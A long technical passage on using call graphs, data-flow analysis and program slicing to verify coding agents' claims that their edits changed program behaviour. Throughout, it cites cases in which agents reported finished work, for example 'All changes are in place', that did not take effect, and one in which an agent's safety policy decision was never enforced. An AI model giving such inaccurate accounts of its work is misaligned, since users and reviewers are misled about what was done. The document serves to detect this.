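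In JavaScript, a program can call `handlers[name]()`, where `name` is set at run time. Chakraborty, Olivares and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Root Cause Quantification for Missing Edges in JavaScript Call Graphs*, traced missing call-graph edges in web applications to their causes. After they corrected the tool's models of built-in functions, property lookups of this kind accounted for 70% of the missing edges.

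Newer figures for Python look better, but they come from programs written as tests. *CPyGraph* (2026) reports 100% recall and 91.4% precision on its own benchmark, which covers call graphs and three other kinds of graph. On the 112 small programs that come with PyCG, it matches PyCG, with no missing arrows in 103 of them. That score guarantees little about real code. Helm and colleagues point out that PyCG gets 92% of the small programs right but finds only 70% of the calls in real applications.

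A call missing from the graph doesn't always cause a false alarm, because the graph may include another call to the same function. On Batik, Doop's graph had only 30.0% of the recorded calls but 65.4% of the methods. The share of methods matters more for deciding whether an edit can run.

### Choosing the entry points

Whether a function counts as dead depends on where the search starts. Suppose the agent in case B also wrote a test that calls `fetch_patiently`. If the check treats tests as entry points, it finds a path from the test to the new function and wrongly passes the edit, even though people who use the program still wait only 5 seconds.

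Suppose there is no such test, but the project also runs as a web service, and its framework calls `fetch_patiently` whenever a request for a certain address arrives. The edit works for users of that service, but a check that starts only from the command-line program won't find the function and wrongly reports it as dead code.

Libraries are even harder to check, because their callers are often in other people's projects. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, a check that started from every function the library offered to outside programs could have classified the 12 dead parts as live, while one that started from the demonstration app would have classified them as dead. Both results are valid, but the agents' task was to build a library that the app would rely on, so the app is the right place to start.

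The choice of entry points generally depends on the agent's claim. "Requests now wait 30 seconds" is about the program as its users start it, so tests should not count as entry points. "I added a test for slow servers" is about what happens when somebody runs the tests, so the search should start from the test run.

Some tools come with the entry points of common frameworks built in. Fallow, for JavaScript and TypeScript, has over 100 plugins for this purpose. It can also check only the files that a pull request changes and return pass, warn or fail. A project with its own way of registering plugins would still need to add its own rules. Microsoft recommends testing any such setup on small examples, including an unused private method that the tools should flag and a plugin that they should not flag.

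### How often dead-code tools are right

In *Is Static Analysis Able to Identify Unnecessary Source Code?* (2019), Haas, Niedermayr and colleagues distinguish three terms that tools tend to conflate. Dead code cannot run, unused code did not run in production over some period, and unnecessary code is code nobody has an interest in keeping. A routine that recovers lost data may go unused for years and still be necessary. A half-built feature may be dead because its developers don't want anyone to run it yet, and an agent's report that it is half-built is then accurate.

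One study tested dead-code tools on 241 classes from five Java projects. The projects' developers had judged 62 of these classes unnecessary. UCDetector, one of the tools, flagged 76 classes, but only 24 of them (32%) were among those 62. Most of the other 52 were classes that the program loads dynamically.

Haas and colleagues also checked by hand which classes could run and found 44 dead ones, all of them unnecessary. Every necessary class could therefore run, so the 52 flags on necessary classes were false alarms about reachability too. At most 24 of UCDetector's flags could have been right, so it missed at least 20 of the 44 dead classes, including some clusters of classes that referred only to each other. The detector built into Eclipse, a popular Java editor, checks only for unused private members and flagged none of the 241 classes.

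The 32% probably doesn't carry over to agents' edits. A tool chose the classes by looking for files that had not changed for a long time and that few other files seemed to depend on. Dynamically loaded classes often look like that to a static tool, so the sample probably contained unusually many of them. Agents' edits are new and can be anywhere in a project.

A search from the entry points detects dead clusters, such as two functions called only by each other, because it never reaches them. Earlier versions of Meta's SCARF examined each definition separately and looked for those without callers. After switching to a search of the complete graph, SCARF removed nearly 50% more dead code from one of Meta's largest codebases.

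SCARF also tries to make up for arrows missing from the static graph. It adds evidence from production logs, such as which web addresses receive requests. It then searches the company's code for the name of anything it is about to delete, and even a mention in plain text can prevent the deletion. Meta accepts that this leaves some dead code in place, because deleting live code is worse. In five years, SCARF deleted more than 100 million lines through over 370,000 change requests. Engineers reviewed many of these and caught some mistakes, but some wrong deletions still reached production, and Meta gives no error rate.

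The logs don't help much in checking an agent's report, because a route the agent just added has had no visitors, whether or not it works. The text search helps more. In case B, the name `fetch_patiently` appears only in its own definition, which is strong evidence of dead code even in a project that uses a lot of reflection. It isn't proof, because a program can assemble a name from pieces, but a false alarm here only wastes a few minutes of a developer's time and doesn't remove a working feature.

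### Methods that reviewers delete

*What to Cut?* (Watanabe, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) measures surplus code in agents' pull requests, though not dead code as such. It tracks 12,343 methods that agents added in 1,664 merged Python pull requests. Before the merge, 323 of the methods (2.6%) were deleted. About three quarters of the pull requests were not revised, so nothing was removed from them. In the 397 that were revised, 9.9% of the 3,257 added methods were deleted.

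Neither percentage measures the share of dead methods. Reviewers also delete methods that run, for example because the requirements changed or the project already had a function for the job, and they can miss methods that nothing calls.

Watanabe and colleagues also trained a model to predict which methods reviewers would delete, excluding deletions of whole files. The model caught 82.5% of the deleted methods, compared with 2.6% for GPT-4o, but only 4.9% of the methods the model flagged were deleted. It used 23 features, including the length of a method, the number of words in its name and the number of calls it makes, but none recorded whether anything called the method.

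## Data-flow analysis: is the changed value ever used?

A search for code that can run passes case C, because `timeout = 30` does run before the next line overwrites it. To catch the fault, a check has to follow the value after the assignment and find out whether anything reads it. Data-flow analysis does this on the control-flow graph, using four terms:

- A definition is a statement that gives a variable a value, such as `timeout = 30`.
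- A use is a place that reads the variable. In `netlib.get(url, timeout=timeout)`, only the second `timeout` is a use, because the first is the name of the library's parameter.
- A definition reaches a statement if execution can get from one to the other without passing another definition of the same variable.
- A variable is live at a point in the program if execution can get from there to a use of it without passing a new definition first.

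An assignment is useless if its variable isn't live immediately afterwards.

### The liveness equations

For each statement n, let use(n) be the variables it reads and def(n) the variables it assigns. The analysis computes two more sets, the variables that are live just before n and just after it:

$$\text{live-in}(n) = \text{use}(n) \cup \bigl(\text{live-out}(n) \setminus \text{def}(n)\bigr)$$

$$\text{live-out}(n) = \bigcup_{s \,\in\, \text{succ}(n)} \text{live-in}(s)$$

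Here succ(n) is the set of statements that can run directly after n. The first equation means that a variable is live before a statement if the statement reads it, or if it is live afterwards and the statement doesn't overwrite it. The second means that a variable is live after a statement if it is live before at least one statement that can come next. Nothing comes after the `return` line, so its live-out set is empty.

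These are the three statements of `fetch` in case C, leaving out the name `netlib`, which none of them assigns:

| n | Statement | use(n) | def(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `timeout = 30` | none | timeout |
| 2 | `timeout = LIMIT` | LIMIT | timeout |
| 3 | `return netlib.get(url, timeout=timeout)` | url, timeout | none |

Each live-in set depends on the sets of later statements, so the analysis starts with empty sets and applies the equations to all the statements again and again:

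| Round | live-in(1) | live-in(2) | live-in(3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | empty | empty | empty |
| 1 | empty | LIMIT | url, timeout |
| 2 | LIMIT | LIMIT, url | url, timeout |
| 3 | LIMIT, url | LIMIT, url | url, timeout |
| 4 | LIMIT, url | LIMIT, url | url, timeout |

In round 2, both `url` and `timeout` are live after statement 2 because statement 3 reads them. The first equation keeps `url` but removes `timeout`, which statement 2 assigns, so `timeout` never enters live-in(2), which is also live-out(1). Since `timeout` isn't live after statement 1, the assignment `timeout = 30` is useless and the check raises an alarm. The assignment in statement 2 passes because `timeout` is in live-out(2).

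### Why the repetition ends

Round 4 changes nothing, so the sets have reached a fixed point, meaning that applying the equations to them gives the same sets back. Kildall (1973), in *A unified approach to global program optimization*, described the procedure for a family of analyses. He proved that it always stops and that the order of visiting the statements doesn't affect the final sets.

We can prove that the liveness procedure stops by counting its additions. Adding a variable to a live-out set can add variables to a live-in set but never removes one. The sets start empty, so they can only grow. With n statements and k variables, there are at most k × n additions, and the procedure ends with the first round that makes none. In case C, it made six of nine possible additions. Kam and Ullman showed in *Monotone Data Flow Analysis Frameworks* (1977) that Kildall's procedure reaches a fixed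 point for every analysis with this one-directional property.

For straight-line code, a single pass from the last statement to the first would be enough. Loops are the reason for repeating it. Suppose an agent makes the program more patient after a failed attempt:

```python
def fetch(url):
    timeout = LIMIT
    while True:
        page = netlib.get(url, timeout=timeout)
        if page:
            return page
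        timeout = 30
```

The only statement that reads the new value is the network call, which comes earlier in the loop body and reads it on the next iteration. A backward pass reaches `timeout = 30` before it processes that call, so after one pass the assignment looks unused. Stopping there would wrongly flag a working edit. The second pass adds `timeout` to the assignment's live-out set, and the check accepts the edit.

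Møller and Schwartzbach give an example with an assignment in the same position, `z = z-1` at the end of a loop. Each iteration assigns `z` a new value before reading it, and nothing reads `z` after the loop, so the analysis still finds the assignment useless when the sets stop growing.

Starting from empty sets also makes the analysis more precise. The equations for a loop can have several solutions, and in some of them a variable counts as live at each statement only because it counts as live at the next one around the loop. Starting from empty sets gives the smallest solution, which contains no such variables.

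### Which assignment replaced the value

Liveness analysis shows that no code reads the 30, and reaching-definitions analysis explains why. It follows the arrows forwards and keeps a set of definitions instead of variables. At each assignment, it removes every earlier definition of the same variable and adds the new one. Where two paths meet, it takes the union of their sets.

In case C, `timeout = 30` enters the set after statement 1 and leaves it at statement 2. Only `timeout = LIMIT` reaches the network call, so the alarm can point to the line that the agent should have deleted. In the correct edit, `timeout = 30` reaches the call.

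Compiler warnings about unused variables often don't cover individual assigned values that are never used. Zhong, Xiang and colleagues (2024) note in *Effective Bug Detection with Unused Definitions* that the C and C++ compiler Clang reports a variable as unused only if nothing in the code ever reads it. Such a warning would miss case C, because the network call reads `timeout`.

Their own tool, ValueCheck, solves the liveness equations and then keeps only those unused values that one developer assigned and another developer's code ignored or overwrote. They chose this filter after studying 42 old bugs that involved unused values, 39 of which fit this pattern. Case C also fits it if the version history lists the agent as an author, because an older line by somebody else overwrites the agent's value. If the agent wrote both lines, the filter would discard the case. The analysis is fast enough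 to run on every edit. ValueCheck took 28 minutes for all of Linux, about 28 million lines, and under 5 seconds on average for a new commit.

### A log line counts as a use

In case D, the 30 goes only into a log line, but the check still passes the edit. Møller and Schwartzbach's equations treat an output statement as a use of every variable in it, so the `print` statement puts `wait` in the live-out set of `wait = 30`. Finding the fault in D requires checking whether the 30 can affect how long the program waits, which slicing can do.

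Removing log lines from a program makes any value that only those lines read appear unused. Xie and Engler's *Using Redundancies to Find Errors* describes a checker for useless assignments in C programs. Its main remaining source of false alarms was values passed only to debugging macros that were switched off, so nothing in the compiled program read them. Xie and Engler switched those macros back on by hand. To check the claim that "requests now wait 30 seconds", it would be better to leave them off, because a value that only a debug message reads can't change the wait.

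Useless code can also hide other useless code. Suppose the agent writes `wait = 30` and then `wait_ms = wait * 1000`, and nothing reads `wait_ms`. The analysis flags the second line but not the first, because the second line counts as a use of `wait`. A check can find both by deleting each flagged line from its copy of the program and rerunning the analysis until it flags nothing more.

### Used on one path but not on another

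Liveness takes a union over the possible next statements, so an edit passes if the changed value is used on just one path. Many claims about edits are true only if the value is used on other paths too. In case r5362 from Yang and colleagues, a user wanted a list of saved sessions to leave out those that already belonged to the project's main branch. The agent added code to look up the main branch's sessions and a loop to filter them out, and reported that the program now removed them before displaying the list. The recorded tests passed. But when the current commit contained a saved checkpoint, an earlier `return` skipped the lookup, so the filter had no main-branch sessions to compare against and removed nothing.

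The looked-up set is live because the filter reads it on some paths. A stricter analysis that requires the lookup on every path to the displayed list would reveal the fault. Møller and Schwartzbach call this a "must" analysis, which combines information from different paths by intersection, while liveness analysis uses union.

The stricter version, which requires a use on every path, would raise false alarms about some working edits. For example, an edit might set `timeout = 30` at the top of a function that checks a cache before requesting a page. When the page is in the cache, the function returns without reading the 30, even though the edit works. Whether one path is enough depends on what the agent claimed. "Requests now wait 30 seconds" is only about calls that go to the network, so one path is enough, whereas the report in r5362 was about every displayed list and needs the stricter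 version.

### Following a value across functions

Case r7419 shows why it isn't enough to look inside the edited function. This is the case of the raised query limit: the agent told the user to refresh and search again for the full results, but the page still passed its own limit of 100 for both actions. In simplified form, with invented names for the functions, the code looked like this:

```python
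def search(query, page_size=20000):      # the default used to be 100
    return service.find(query, limit=page_size)

def on_search(query):
    return search(query, page_size=100)

def on_refresh(query):
    return search(query, page_size=100)
```

`search` reads `page_size`, so the variable is live at the start of the function, and an analysis of `search` alone would find no problem with the edit.

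To extend the analysis across functions, we can treat each call as a set of assignments to the function's parameters. Calling `search(query, page_size=100)` has the same effect as running `page_size = 100` just before the function's first line. A default is an assignment that happens only when a call omits the argument, so we need to check whether any call on the promised path omits it.

1. Find the parameter whose default changed, here `page_size`.
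2. Start from the actions that the report promised would behave differently, here searching and refreshing.
3. Use the call graph to list every call to `search` that execution can reach from those actions.
4. Look for a call that doesn't set `page_size`. If there is none, the new default can't affect the promised behaviour, and the check raises an alarm.

Both calls in the example pass the argument explicitly, so 20,000 never reaches the query. Step 2 matters for the same reason as the choice of entry points in dead-code detection. If a nightly export script also called `search(query)`, a check of the whole program would pass the edit even though the user's search page still showed 100 results.

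Sometimes a call passes on a value that came from elsewhere. If `on_search` called a helper that had its own default of `size=100`, and the helper called `search(query, page_size=size)`, the check would have to repeat the analysis for `size`. It continues from caller to caller until it reaches a constant or input from outside the program.

Some ways of calling a Python function can cause the check to miss a problem or raise a false alarm. In `search(query, **options)`, the call doesn't show whether the `options` dictionary contains `page_size`. A cautious check must assume it might not, and so may miss an overridden default. Some functions use the default when they receive `page_size=None`. Such a call does set the argument, so the check could wrongly report that the default is overridden.

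Yang and colleagues don't say how the page in r7419 communicates with the service. If it sends requests over the network, the service's call graph has no arrow from the page, and the check in step 3 would find no calls. The check would then have to search the page's code for the field name `pageSize` to find the 100.

### Settings nobody reads and results nobody checks

The reverse of r7419 is a function that ignores what its callers pass. Zhong and colleagues found an example in NFS-ganesha, a file server. Its users can set the buffer size for log messages, and zero should make the server write each message immediately. The function that opens the log file receives this setting as the parameter `bufsz` but overwrites it with 1400, so the user's choice has no effect. Liveness analysis finds this without examining the callers, because `bufsz` isn't live at the start of the function. If an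 agent changed the setting and reported a new buffer size, the report would be false.

An agent can also add a setting that no code looks up. Suppose it writes `request_timeout = 30` in a settings file, but the program reads only `timeout`. A text search for the new name, like the one for `fetch_patiently`, finds no code that uses it. That is strong evidence, but not proof, that the edit has no effect. The search can also miss an unused setting if the name appears in the code but the program discards the value, as with `bufsz`.

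Results can go unused in the same way. Xie and Engler give an example from the Linux kernel, where a function waits in a loop for a network connection. If a signal interrupts the wait, the function stores an error code in `err` and leaves the loop. It then returns 0, the code for success, whatever `err` contains. The caller therefore treats the operation as successful when it should have tried again. The checker flagged the assignment because no path reads `err` after it.

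Safety checks can fail like this too. Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, tested skyvern, a program that lets a language model operate a web browser. Its policy engine denied a forbidden click in every run, but the code that carries out the clicks never read the decision. In its simplest form, this fault takes two lines:

```python
decision = policy.check(action)
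perform(action)
```

Here `decision` isn't live after the first line, so the check raises an alarm. If the program also logged the decision, the alarm would disappear, as in case D. The check would then have to determine whether any code between the decision and the click reads `decision`, such as an `if` statement that can prevent the click.

A line can still have an effect when its assignment is useless. The call to `policy.check` might count attempts or alert an administrator, even if nothing reads its result. In `old = netlib.set_timeout(30)`, `old` may go unused, but the call still changes the timeout for every later request. The alarm should therefore cover only the unused value in `decision` or `old`, since the call may have other effects.

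### Harmless unused values

Many unused values are harmless. In four large C and C++ programs, Zhong and colleagues found 9,542 unused values where two developers' code met. Their filters removed 9,332, mostly values that developers had marked as unused or results that programmers usually ignore, such as the number C's `printf` returns. Developers confirmed 154 of the remaining 210 as bugs.

These figures don't directly measure false alarms about agents' reports. Most of the 9,332 values were indeed unused, and the filters removed them only because they didn't point to a bug. If an agent had reported that one of those unused values changed the program's behaviour, an alarm would have been correct. But an agent that adds a `printf` line makes no claim about the number `printf` returns. A check can avoid most harmless cases by looking only at the assignments that a claim depends on.

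### Where the analysis loses track of a value

So far, every value has been in a named variable. Programs also keep values in places that the analysis can't easily identify, such as a dictionary with two names:

```python
def fetch(url):
    options = {"timeout": LIMIT}
    settings = options
    settings["timeout"] = 30
    return netlib.get(url, **options)
```

This edit works. In Python, `settings = options` creates a second name (an alias) for the same dictionary, so the network call receives the value 30. An analysis that treated the two names as separate variables would find no use of `settings` after the change and raise a false alarm.

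If the second line of the body were `settings = dict(options)`, it would copy `options`. The 30 would go into the copy and the call would read the original, so the edit would have no effect. An analysis that can't distinguish an alias from a copy can't rule out that the call reads the 30, so it misses the fault.

The same choice comes up wherever a value moves out of sight. The analysis can assume that nobody reads it and risk false alarms, or assume that somebody might and risk misses. These invented examples show both errors:

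| Where the value goes | False alarm if the analysis assumes no reader | Miss if it assumes a reader |
|---|---|---|
| A field of an object | A library looks the field up by name | The agent set the timeout on one client, but requests go through another |
| A list or dictionary | The program computes the key as it runs | The agent changed the entry for uploads, but the claim was about downloads |
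| A database | A separate program reads the column | No program reads the column |
| A settings file | The program assembles the setting's name | The program loads the setting and ignores it |
| Code in another language | A web page displays the field that a Python server sends | The web page ignores the field |

Bug-finding tools are generally designed to miss some bugs rather than raise false alarms. Xie and Engler followed only local variables whose memory address the program never takes, which rules out most aliases. ValueCheck covers more because it treats each field of a data structure as a separate variable. But if a pointer might refer to a variable, ValueCheck counts the variable as used. A checker for agents' edits that followed the same rules would raise few false alarms but miss many inert changes to shared objects.

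### When one table entry matters

Dictionaries and tables cause trouble even without aliases, because a program's behaviour can depend on a single entry:

```python
LIMITS = {"page": 5, "upload": 30}       # "upload" used to be 5

def fetch(url):
    return netlib.get(url, timeout=LIMITS["page"])
```

Suppose the agent reports that page fetches now wait 30 seconds. A tool that records only which functions use which named definitions would find that the agent changed `LIMITS` and that `fetch` uses `LIMITS`. It would conclude that the edit took effect, even though `fetch` reads a different entry from the one the agent changed.

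Hsu, Chi and Everett (2026) point out in *EA-Graph* that most code graphs available to coding agents have this limitation. The graphs represent symbols (named things such as functions and tables), so the table has a node but its entries don't. EA-Graph identifies each entry by the kind of storage, the location of the container and the position inside it. It treats two entries of the same table as separate, but counts a change to the whole table as a change to every entry. It also follows aliases back to the original definition, so an entry with three names still has one identity. With these rules, a check could establish that the agent changed `LIMITS["upload"]` and that `fetch` reads only `LIMITS["page"]`.

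Hsu and colleagues built EA-Graph for the related problem of determining which of an agent's earlier test results still hold after an outside update. They generated seven artificial projects, each with 96 behaviours, and knew exactly which values each behaviour depended on. An update affected about 17 of the 96. A file-level comparison marked about 88 as possibly affected, including about 71 of the 79 unaffected ones, because most behaviours read something from a changed file. If an agent claimed that the update had changed one of those 71, a file-level check would wrongly accept the claim.

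The figures compare files with entries, so they don't show how many misses a graph of symbols would produce. The artificial projects may also have contained more indirection than ordinary code. EA-Graph's design covers settings and database columns too, but the experiment didn't test them on real systems. Giving each entry a separate identity also doesn't help when the program chooses the entry at run time. If `fetch` read `LIMITS[kind]` and the user supplied `kind`, EA-Graph's rules would link the function to the whole table, and the edit to the upload limit would pass again.

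## Program slicing: can the change reach the promised output?

Data-flow analysis passes case D because a log line prints the 30. To catch the fault, a check must determine whether the 30 can affect the network call's timeout, which program slicing does. A slice is the set of statements that can affect a chosen point in a program, or the set that the chosen point can affect.

In *Program Slicing*, Weiser (1981) proposed slices as a debugging aid, because a programmer who sees a wrong value wants to read only the code that could have produced it. Each slice is defined by a slicing criterion, which consists of a statement and a set of variables. The slice is what remains of the program after deleting statements while keeping the values of those variables the same just before the chosen statement runs.

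For the claim that "requests now wait 30 seconds", the criterion is the network call and the variable `timeout`. In case D, the slice inside `fetch` is

```python
def fetch(url):
    timeout = LIMIT
    return netlib.get(url, timeout=timeout)
```

together with the line that sets `LIMIT` and the calls that lead to `fetch`. Deleting `wait = 30` and the `print` line leaves every timeout at 5, so neither belongs in the slice. If the criterion were the `print` line and the variable `wait`, the slice would contain `wait = 30` and leave out `LIMIT`.

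No algorithm can always find the smallest slice, because that would require deciding whether two pieces of code compute the same function. Practical slicers therefore keep every statement that might affect the output.

### Data dependence and control dependence

In this version of the program, only some requests get the long wait:

```python
def fetch(url, slow):
    timeout = LIMIT                            # line 1
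    if slow:                                   # line 2
        timeout = 30                           # line 3
    return netlib.get(url, timeout=timeout)    # line 4
```

Line 4 is data dependent on lines 1 and 3, because both definitions of `timeout` reach it. Reaching-definitions analysis computes exactly this relation.

Line 3 is control dependent on line 2, which means, informally, that the condition on line 2 can affect how many times line 3 executes (Sridharan, Fink and Bodík, *Thin Slicing*, 2007). Line 2 stores no value that line 4 could read, but changing `if slow:` to `if True:` would still change the wait for some requests.

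A program dependence graph has a node for each statement or condition and an arrow for each dependence. Here, data arrows run from lines 1 and 3 to line 4, and a control arrow runs from line 2 to line 3. Following the arrows backwards from line 4 gives the backward slice, which contains all four lines. Following them forwards from line 2 gives the forward slice, which contains lines 2, 3 and 4. Once the graph exists, computing a slice means searching along its arrows, like finding the reachable functions in a call graph.

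### The check, step by step

1. Write the promised output as a criterion.
2. Build the dependence graph of the new version and compute the forward slice of every line that the agent added.
3. Build the graph of the old version and compute the forward slice of every line that the agent deleted. A replaced line counts as one deletion and one addition.
4. If none of these slices contains the criterion, raise an alarm.

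If A is the set of added lines, R the set of removed lines, O the promised output and F the forward slice in the old or new version, the check raises an alarm when

$$O \cap \bigl(F_{\text{new}}(A) \cup F_{\text{old}}(R)\bigr) = \varnothing.$$

The graph needs a separate node for each argument of a call. Otherwise, an edit that only tidies up `url` would reach the network call, and the check would wrongly report that the edit can affect the timeout.

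In case D, the forward slice of `wait = 30` contains only that line and the `print` line. Nothing depends on the `print` line, so the slice does not include the network call, and the check correctly raises an alarm.

This result assumes that the slicer ignores exceptions. If printing fails, Python abandons the function and never makes the network call, so strictly the call depends on the `print` line. Sridharan and colleagues note that Java slicers face the same problem, because many statements depend on whether an earlier one throws an exception. If a slicer draws arrows for these dependences, it finds a path from the 30 through the `print` line to the call and misses the fault. Leaving the arrows out gives the right answer for D, but the slicer then misses edits that do take effect through an exception.

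In case E, the agent replaced `timeout = LIMIT` with `timeout = min(30, LIMIT)`. The forward slice of the new line contains the timeout argument, so the edit passes the check although requests still wait 5 seconds. Weiser describes a simpler case, in which a statement reads a variable and stores the same value back. That statement could be left out of a slice, but data-flow information covers only which variables a statement reads and changes, not what it computes. Detecting case E requires comparing how the old and new versions behave.

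The check can also miss Case B if the slicing criterion is too broad. The function `fetch_patiently` is never called, but it contains its own network call, and the 30 reaches that call. The criterion must therefore include only the network calls that execution can reach from `main`.

When the agent deletes a line, the check needs the old version of the program because the new version has no line to start from. Suppose `fetch` used to set `timeout = 30` and then cap it with `timeout = min(timeout, LIMIT)`, and the agent deletes the cap. In the old version, the forward slice of the deleted line contains the timeout argument, so the edit correctly passes. If the agent had deleted a cap on a number that only a log line used, the slice would not contain the argument and the check would raise an alarm.

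Searching backwards from the criterion gives the same verdicts. The check computes one backward slice in each version and looks for the changed lines in that slice. This takes less work when an agent has edited hundreds of lines but made only a few claims.

### Matching each return to its call

Slicing a whole program raises a difficulty that doesn't exist inside a single function. In this example, a helper converts minutes to seconds:

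```python
def seconds(minutes):
    return minutes * 60

def fetch(url):
    return netlib.get(url, timeout=seconds(1))

def log_wait():
    print("waiting up to", seconds(2), "seconds")    # used to be seconds(1)
```

The agent changed the number in `log_wait` and reported that requests now wait two minutes. A simple search follows the 2 into `seconds` and out through its `return` line. Both `log_wait` and `fetch` call `seconds`, so the search continues into `fetch` and reaches the network call. No execution can follow that path, because a call from `log_wait` always returns to `log_wait`. The false path makes the check accept an edit that doesn't change how long requests wait.

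*Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs* (Horwitz, Reps and Binkley, 1990) demonstrates this weakness in Weiser's original method with a small program that adds up the numbers from 1 to 10. For a slice on a value that the running total cannot affect, Weiser's method returns the entire program, including all the code for the total.

Their solution begins by working out, for each function, which inputs can affect which outputs. At every call, they then add a summary arrow from each argument to the results it can affect. A forward slice takes two passes over the graph:

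- The first pass moves within functions and out to their callers. When it meets a call, it crosses by the summary arrow and does not enter the called function.
- The second pass starts from everything marked so far and goes down into called functions, but never back up to a caller.

In the example, the first pass goes from the 2, across the call, to the printed number. The second pass enters `seconds`, marks the `return` line and stops without marking anything in `fetch`, so the check raises an alarm.

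Computing the summary arrows takes most of the time, but the slicer has to do it only once for each version of the program. After that, each slice takes time proportional to the size of the graph, so checking twenty claims doesn't take much longer than checking one.

Libraries often come without source code, so the slicer can't compute their summary arrows. Horwitz and colleagues then assume that every input can affect every output. A "no path" result is still reliable under this assumption, but the slicer also finds false paths. Suppose a program loads its settings with `load(path, verbose=False)` and the agent changes only `verbose`. The slicer then finds a path from `verbose` to every setting, including the timeout. Somebody who knows the library can remove the false path by writing a summary for `load` by hand.

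### Large slices let inert changes through

The check raises an alarm only when an edit lies outside the slice of the promised output, so it catches fewer ineffective edits as slices grow. Binkley, Gold and Harman computed every slice of 43 programs, the largest with 136,000 lines, for *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007). With their most precise slicer, the average slice contained just under a third of the program.

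If inert edits fell on random lines, about a third of them would therefore have a path to a typical output, and the check would miss them. The real share of misses is probably higher, because agents look for code that seems related to the request, and such code is more likely to be in the slice.

Slices grew by 50% when the slicer did not match returns to calls, which would bring the average to about half of the program. Slices made of whole functions were a third larger than slices made of statements. The larger problem for this check is that a function-level slicer can't distinguish between lines in the same function, so it would accept any edit inside `fetch`, including C and D.

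Binkley, Gold and Harman also varied the pointer analysis, the treatment of structure fields and the removal of dead code, but these had about a tenth as much influence on slice size. More precise pointer analysis may improve particular verdicts, but it is unlikely to make the average slice small.

One remedy is to give each statement in a forward slice a relevance score, as *Probabilistic Slicing for Predictive Impact Analysis* does, because a change is more likely to affect some statements than others. A checker could use these scores to decide which accepted edits a person should look at first. But a low score doesn't refute the agent's claim, since an unlikely effect is still possible.

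### Thin and dynamic slices

Thin slicing makes slices smaller by keeping only the statements that compute the value at the chosen point or copy it there. Sridharan and colleagues illustrate it with a Java program that should print first names but prints "Joh" for "John Doe". The mistake is in the line that extracts the first name from the full name. An ordinary slice from the printing line contains all the code shown, including the lines that build and fetch the list of names. The thin slice has six statements, including the faulty one.

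"Thin Slicing" simulated a programmer who starts at the point of interest and works outwards, inspecting statements until they find the one they need. With thin slices, the programmer inspected 3.3 times fewer statements than with traditional slices in debugging tasks, and 9.4 times fewer in program-understanding tasks.

Thin slices leave out control dependences. This removes the path through the `print` line in case D, so a check based on thin slices would correctly raise an alarm even if the slicer models exceptions. But it also removes the path from `if slow:` to the network call. If an agent changed that condition to `if slow or mobile:`, more requests would wait 30 seconds, and the check would wrongly report that the edit has no effect. Thin slices also leave out the statements that determine which object a program reads from, so the check can miss the effect of an edit that switches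 `fetch` to a different settings object. Thin slices are useful for showing a reviewer how a value moves through the program, but an ordinary slice is a safer basis for an alarm.

Dynamic slicing follows only the dependences that occurred in a particular run. If `slow` is false in that run, the dynamic slice of `timeout` at the network call contains `timeout = LIMIT` but not `timeout = 30`. The slice is smaller, but it applies only to that run, and another request might well use the timeout of 30.

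A dynamic slice can even leave out a change that affected the recorded run. Suppose an agent turns off the long wait:

```python
def fetch(url):
    slow = False                               # used to be True
    timeout = LIMIT
    if slow:
        timeout = 30
    return netlib.get(url, timeout=timeout)
```

The edit shortens the wait from 30 seconds to 5. In a run of the new version, the timeout comes from `timeout = LIMIT`, which depends on neither `slow` nor the condition, so the dynamic slice does not contain the edited line. A run of the old version shows the connection, because `slow = True` led to `timeout = 30`. A check that uses dynamic slices therefore has to record runs of both versions.

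An edited line can also be in a dynamic slice without having an effect. In case E, `min` reads the 30 in every run, so the dynamic slice always includes the edited line even though the result never changes. Whether a slice includes the 30 can also depend on how the agent wrote the cap. If the agent used an `if` statement that replaces the 30 with `LIMIT`, a slice that is both thin and dynamic would correctly leave out the 30 when the limit is 5, because only the value of `LIMIT` is copied to the call.

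### A live edit on the wrong screen

In case r7420 from Yang and colleagues, a user wanted to choose a domain from a dropdown list. The agent updated a component called `IpMappingForm` and the backend, got the project to build, and reported "All changes are in place". But the page also had its own inline controls for adding and editing entries, which did not use the component and still had plain text boxes.

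If any screen displays `IpMappingForm`, the edit is live. Dead-code detection will find the new code reachable, and data-flow analysis will find a use for the list of domains. The verdict of a slicing check depends on the criterion:

| Promised output | Does the edit's slice contain it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The domain field in `IpMappingForm` | Yes | Pass |
| The domain field for adding an entry on the page | No | Alarm |
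| The domain field for editing an entry on the page | No | Alarm |

The slicing criterion should be the type of field rather than its text, because the agent also changed the backend, and backend data may appear in the inline controls whether they are text boxes or dropdowns.

A claim like this one covers several outputs. Binkley and Gallagher's survey *Program Slicing* (which shares its title with Weiser's paper) extends slicing to several points by taking the union of their slices. For r7420, the union of the slices for all three fields would give the wrong answer, because the check would pass even if an edit reached only one field. "All changes are in place" implies a change in every field, so the check has to slice for each field separately and raise an alarm if any of them lacks a path from an edit.

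Agents can easily end up in the wrong component because they mostly find code by searching for keywords. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* that such a search shows where a word occurs but not which code uses which. They had the agent Codex locate the functions to change in 274 reported software issues. For about 17% of the issues, its five best guesses left out at least one of those functions. Adding comments that listed each function's callers and each class's parents raised the success rate by only 2.2 percentage points.

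Lin and colleagues also describe how a single timeout in a settings file may affect a database connection pool, a load balancer and a circuit breaker (a component that stops sending requests to a failing service). The verdict on a change to that timeout depends heavily on the chosen criterion. With a criterion of "any timeout in the program", almost any claim about the setting would pass. If a user complained about slow database connections, the check needs to start from the connection pool.

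### Claims that dependence does not express

A slicing criterion consists of a statement and some variables, so the promised output has to be a value that the program holds somewhere. The running example meets this requirement because the wait passes through `timeout` on its way to the network call. Many claims in work reports have no such variable:

- "The page now loads faster" is about running time.
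- "The import uses half as much memory" is about how much data the program holds at once.
- "I made the parser easier to read" is about the text, and a good edit of this kind leaves every output as it was.

Choosing a convenient variable anyway can give a misleading result. Suppose an agent adds a cache to `fetch` to make it faster. The forward slice of the cache contains the returned page, so the check finds a path. That path shows only that the cache can affect which page the user gets, not that the program became faster. It may be a reason to worry about outdated pages.

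Claims about programs that hang need similar care:

```python
def fetch(url):
    while not ready:      # nothing ever sets ready
        pass
    return netlib.get(url, timeout=LIMIT)
```

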